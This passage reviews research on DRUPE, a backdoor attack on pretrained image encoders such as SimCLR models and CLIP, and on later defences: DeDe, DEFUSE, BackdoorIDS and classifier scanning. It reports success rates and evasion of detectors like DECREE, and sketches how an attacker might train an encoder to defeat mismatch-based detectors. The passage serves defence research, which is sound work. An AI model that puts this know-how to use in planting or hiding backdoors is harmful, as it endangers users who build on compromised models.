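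Two lighter repairs weakened the backdoor less. Fine-tuning, which continues the encoder's training, lowered the attack's success rate on traffic signs from 97.22% to 81.15%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate before fine-tuning, lowered it to 85.25%. Both also lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points, a poor trade when the backdoor still works more than 80% of the time.

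The attack's success also depends on which reference inputs are used. The success rate was 68.23% when the researchers chose three pictures whose embeddings were outliers in the target class, 99.16% with three typical pictures, and 96.31% on average over five random selections. An attacker is unlikely to pick three outliers by chance, and could lower the risk by collecting more pictures.

The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker had more unlabelled images. On traffic signs, the success rate was 84.60% with images equal in number to 5% of the pretraining set, and 97.22% with 20%. In the nine main pairs, these images came from the encoder's own pretraining set. A dishonest provider would have that set, but someone who downloads an encoder and republishes it often would not.

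The CLIP experiment is closer to this second situation, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images instead and trained the image encoder to give poisoned images embeddings close to that of a sentence about trucks. They then tested zero-shot classification on STL-10.

| Attack on CLIP | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy | Similarity, poisoned / clean | Relative distance |
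|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.53% | 92.08% | 0.89 / 0.72 | 12.57 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 43.74% | 93.86% | 0.86 / 0.61 | 4.46 |
| DRUPE | 91.37% | 90.26% | 0.73 / 0.75 | 1.28 |

DECREE detected the two earlier attacks on CLIP but missed DRUPE. Hiding lowered the attack's success rate more here than in the main experiments, to about eight points below BadEncoder's. It may also have lowered accuracy more. Jia and colleagues had measured 94.60% accuracy for the clean CLIP model on the same task, over four points above DRUPE's result. The two papers' test conditions may differ slightly, but a user who compared a downloaded copy of CLIP with published scores might notice a gap of that size.

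### The reviewers' concerns

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published a short review alongside the DRUPE paper, under a policy that was new in 2024. According to the symposium's *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference*, the organisers hoped that reviewers would accept more papers if their criticisms were published. Authors could reply, or revise the paper to have a concern removed, so the published concerns are those that revisions had not resolved.

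The reviewers accepted the DRUPE paper because the attack evaded leading defences and improved on earlier attacks, and because the experiments were extensive. Their first concern was that DRUPE resembled AdvEmbed. Tao and colleagues responded with arguments about the method, and also reported that AdvEmbed's relative distance was almost three times DRUPE's and that DECREE detected AdvEmbed every time. The second result is the stronger answer because it shows that AdvEmbed lacked DRUPE's ability to evade DECREE.

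The reviewers also noted that all the experiments used images. The paper outlines how the attack might work on text encoders, by rewording a few reference texts instead of cropping pictures, but Tao and colleagues didn't test this. Their published reply addresses only AdvEmbed, not this concern.

The last concern was that SimCLR and ResNets were already somewhat dated. The paper includes one test on a newer combination, the Mugs training method with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate. After pretraining on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on traffic signs was 84.00%, 13 points lower than with SimCLR and a ResNet. Benign accuracy was 80.20%, compared with 80.90% for a clean encoder. DECREE missed the backdoor, and Beatrix was right 47.75% of the time. The reviewers considered this a hint that DRUPE could work on recent encoders, but not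 a thorough test. It is also unclear whether the lower success rate is due to DRUPE or whether such encoders are harder to backdoor, because the paper gives no BadEncoder result for the same encoder.

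## How DRUPE has fared in other groups' tests

DRUPE makes poisoned embeddings look normal as a set, but each one still doesn't match its image. For example, a photograph of a cat with the trigger may get an ordinary truck embedding. This is hard to detect from the embedding alone, but a detector that also uses the photograph can find the mismatch. An attacker can't easily remove the mismatch, because the downstream classifier outputs "truck" only if the embedding resembles a truck's. Three later defences look for this mismatch, and their developers tested all three on DRUPE.

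### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder, a second network that reconstructs each image from its embedding. An embedding holds too little detail for this, so the decoder also gets a few small patches of the original image. These patches cover about 10% of the image during training but only about 1% in use, which forces the decoder to rely on the embedding. For an ordinary cat image, the embedding and the patches both represent a cat, and the result resembles the input. For a triggered cat image, the decoder has to combine a truck embedding with patches of a cat, so the result should match the input poorly. DeDe flags an image if the pixel error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

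Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on 10,000 images, half of them triggered. With a decoder trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset used to plant the backdoor, DeDe caught 97.6% of DRUPE's triggered images and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the clean ones. With a decoder trained on STL-10, it caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 7.9%. Filtering images with DeDe cut the attack's success rate from at least 97% to about 2% or less on all three downstream tasks.

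DRUPE's hiding did not protect it from DeDe, which had an AUC of 0.997 on DRUPE and 0.981 on BadEncoder. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. But the AUC of ASSET, an older detector that trains a network to separate poisoned images from a known clean set, fell from 0.978 on BadEncoder to 0.858 on DRUPE. Hou and colleagues also confirmed that DECREE detects a BadEncoder encoder but misses a DRUPE one.

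*DEFUSE*, which appeared in August 2026, uses a stronger image generator. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a pretrained text-to-image model, to generate pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. The new picture can't match the original pixel by pixel, because an embedding discards most of the fine detail, so DEFUSE compares what the two pictures show. It embeds both with a separate encoder, DINOv2, and flags the input if the two embeddings are too different.

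The DEFUSE researchers trained their DRUPE encoder on larger images, 224 by 224 pixels, with a trigger covering about 5% of the area. The detector caught 80.2% of the triggered images (its recall), and 84.7% of its alarms were correct (its precision). A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 if half the images carry the trigger.

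DEFUSE's AUPRC was 0.81 on DRUPE and 0.89 on BadEncoder. Its score on DRUPE tied for the lowest among the seven attacks in the test, so hiding in the embeddings may have helped DRUPE a little.

### Masking the image step by step

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) investigates the cause of the mismatch. On a backdoored encoder, the embedding of a triggered image depends almost entirely on the trigger, so covering other parts of the image barely changes it. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding shifts abruptly from "truck" to one that reflects the parts of the cat still visible. The embedding of a clean image changes more gradually.

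BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are covered. It embeds every version and uses the distances between the first five embeddings to estimate how much a normal step changes the embedding. A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that are close together on this scale. BackdoorIDS flags the image if there is more than one group. The method needs no training and no clean images.

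*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) had already used a similar idea. It moves a single mask across the image and checks whether the resulting similarities form two groups. The paper reports tests on BadEncoder and several data-poisoning attacks, but not on DRUPE.

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on a DRUPE encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with a traffic-sign classifier on top. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the image. BackdoorIDS caught 523 of 632 triggered images (82.75%), with a reported false-alarm rate of 19.18%. The attack success rate fell from 83.05% to 7.59%. Benign accuracy also fell, from 74.99% to 55.95%, because the researchers counted every flagged clean image as an error.

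The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It also reports 2,138 false alarms among 11,998 clean images (17.8%), and its accuracy figure for the images that passed implies an overall accuracy of about 64% (own calculation). SampDetox, a defence that tries to clean every image instead of rejecting suspicious ones, cut the attack's success rate to 14.37% and kept 60.89% accuracy. BackdoorIDS stopped more attacks, but whether it lost more accuracy depends on which figure is right.

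About four in five alarms were false (2,138 false, 523 correct) in a test where 5% of the images carried the trigger. Most real systems would probably see a much smaller share. If one image in 1,000 carried the trigger and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine (own calculation). DeDe has the same problem to a lesser degree. When Hou and colleagues reduced the share of triggered images to 1%, DeDe caught 98.5% of them but also flagged 3.1% of the clean images, so about three in four alarms were false.

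The backdoor worked on only 49% of the images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught, so the misses were less dangerous than the miss rate suggests. This makes sense, because covering the trigger causes no jump if the trigger has little effect on the image. The attack in this test was also weaker than the original, which had a success rate of 97.22% on the same traffic-sign task.

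### Why DeDe's results varied so much

Both Huang and colleagues and the DEFUSE researchers also tested DeDe on DRUPE, with much worse results than Hou and colleagues.

| Who tested DeDe on DRUPE | Image size | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, decoder trained on CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Hou and colleagues, decoder trained on STL-10 | 32 × 32 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
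| Huang and colleagues, decoder trained on STL-10 | 32 × 32 | 69.94% | 20.94% |
| *DEFUSE* | 224 × 224 | 38.1% | about 13% |

The last figure is an own calculation from the reported precision, assuming that half the test images were triggered.

The DEFUSE researchers attribute DeDe's poor results to the larger images, which are harder to redraw and make pixel errors less informative. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues used images of the same size in their CLIP tests, where DeDe perfectly separated clean images from those triggered by Carlini and Terzis's attack. In the DEFUSE test of the same attack, DeDe's AUPRC was only 0.59.

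Another possible cause is the patches that DeDe gives its decoder. If they reveal enough of the picture, the decoder can redraw it with little use of the embedding, and the mismatch disappears. The DEFUSE paper tested this on small traffic-sign images by shrinking the trigger. With a trigger four pixels wide, DeDe's AUC fell to 0.824, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. This could matter for DRUPE, because an attacker can choose a small trigger.

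Both groups that retested DeDe were promoting a competing detector and had less reason to tune DeDe well. Each group also seems to have tested only one DRUPE encoder, using a different dataset and trigger from the other group. The results therefore can't establish which detector works best against DRUPE, but they show that DeDe's near-perfect score does not carry over reliably to other settings.

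### A detector that needs only the embeddings

The DEFUSE comparison also includes a local-density detector, which checks whether an embedding is more isolated than its nearest neighbours are, but the paper does not discuss that detector's result. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) had proposed such detectors for finding poisoned images in CLIP's training data.

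| AUPRC in the *DEFUSE* tests | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Local density | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| DeDe | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| DEFUSE | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The local-density detector did much better on DRUPE than on BadEncoder, and nearly as well as DEFUSE. This is probably because BadEncoder packs its poisoned embeddings into one tight group. If half the test images contain the trigger, each poisoned embedding is surrounded by others packed just as closely, so none looks isolated. DRUPE spreads the poisoned embeddings among clean ones, where differences in spacing are easier to detect.

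This result challenges Tao and colleagues' claim that poisoned and clean embeddings are indistinguishable, because a local-density detector uses the embeddings, not the images. The DEFUSE researchers' version of DRUPE may have been less well hidden than the original. They report its 99.8% success rate but not its pairwise similarity or relative distributional distance.

DECREE's low score on DRUPE is weak evidence of how well DRUPE hides, because DECREE did equally badly on BadEncoder, which it was built to catch. DECREE is designed to judge whole encoders, and the patch it recovers may not reliably identify which images carry the trigger. Hou and colleagues saw the same problem when DECREE correctly flagged their BadEncoder encoder, but using its patch to pick out triggered images was worse than guessing.

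### Scanning the downstream classifier

A user who has already built a classifier can scan the classifier instead of the encoder. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) starts from a scanner called MMBD, which searches for an artificial input for each class that makes the classifier choose that class by the widest possible margin. A backdoor's target class should reach an unusually wide margin because the input can combine the effects of the trigger and the class's ordinary features. But some clean classes are so distinctive that they also reach wide margins, which can hide the backdoor.

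Class subspace orthogonalization removes much of this advantage. The defender uses a few clean images of each class, ten in most experiments, to find the internal features that normally identify that class. The defender then penalizes the search for using those features. The penalty lowers the margin for clean classes, but the target class can still reach a wide margin through the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, scanning each classifier five times with each version. They counted a scan as a success only if it detected the backdoor and identified the right target class. The success rate rose from 4% (1 of 25 scans) to 60% (15 of 25).

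This is a large improvement, but five classifiers are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Repeated scans of one classifier are not independent, so the 60% could mean that the scanner always caught three classifiers and never caught the other two. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for classifiers built on clean encoders, but on clean traffic-sign classifiers of another type, the improved scanner raised false alarms in 14% of scans.

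Like Neural Cleanse, this scanner can miss a backdoor that targets a task other than the user's. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends specialised encoder scanning rather than classifier checks alone.

### Attackers who adapt

These defences have had little testing against attackers who know how they work. Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on noisy and compressed images but report no test against an attacker trying to evade it. Yang and colleagues designed attacks against their own method and still detected at least 90% of them, but those attacks poisoned an ordinary classifier's training data and did not involve DRUPE.

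The DEFUSE researchers added faint noise to triggered images, calculated to make the rebuilt picture look more like the input. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise before screening raised it to 0.90. Putting up to 30,000 poisoned images into the generator's training data had little effect.

However, DRUPE assumes the attacker controls the encoder's training, and none of the three groups that exploit the mismatch tested its detector against an encoder trained to evade it. In principle, an attacker could train the encoder so that a decoder can still redraw the cat from its embedding while the classifier labels the embedding a truck. It is unknown how often the attack would still succeed with an encoder trained this way.

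Two later attacks, INACTIVE and IPBA, limit the distance between poisoned and clean embeddings, as DRUPE does, and use triggers that are hard to see. *IPBA* (2025) targets encoders that several parties train together without sharing their data. It reports that DECREE flagged none of its encoders.

### What this means for someone who downloads an encoder

DeDe, DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS screen inputs rather than scan the encoder. They can stop many attacks while a system is running, even if the user never learns whether the encoder has a backdoor. But like Beatrix, they need a triggered image to find anything, so a user can't run them once on ordinary photographs and conclude that the encoder is safe.

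For small encoders, screening takes a manageable amount of computation. Hou and colleagues trained a decoder for DRUPE in about 70 minutes on one consumer graphics card. BackdoorIDS needs no training and took 0.032 seconds per image in the DRUPE test. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A website that accepts photographs could send flagged ones to a person for review, but a car can't stop reading traffic signs whenever a detector flags an image.

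Screening could also help determine whether the encoder is compromised. Once a detector has caught an image that does contain the trigger, the user can test the suspicious patch on other pictures, just as they could test a patch that DECREE recovers. However, a patch can sometimes fool a clean model too.

No test described here shows that a scanner can reliably find DRUPE in an encoder before anyone builds on that encoder, so a clean DECREE result is weak evidence of safety. Getting the encoder from its original publisher and checking that the file is unchanged protects against a third party who alters and republishes it, but not against a dishonest publisher. DEFUSE requires the user to trust DINOv2, and a user who does might be better off using DINOv2 instead of the suspect encoder, if it suits the task.

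Retraining the whole model roughly halved DRUPE's success rate, but retraining does not work against every backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built one that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder. DECREE flagged none of their backdoored models, and DeDe did little better than guessing while rejecting 79% to 89% of clean images. CLIP-Inspector, a scanner made for CLIP, detected all five of their CLIP models. The study did not test DRUPE, so it is unclear whether CLIP-Inspector would detect it.

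A publisher can also unknowingly release an encoder with a backdoor that nobody planted. When the researchers who developed the local-density detectors searched Conceptual Captions, a public set of about 3 million captioned images, they found several similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They suspected that models had learned the picture as a trigger, and recovered the pattern from a CLIP model they had trained on the set and from a model trained on a related set of 12 million images and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project. This is not evidence that anyone has used DRUPE outside research.
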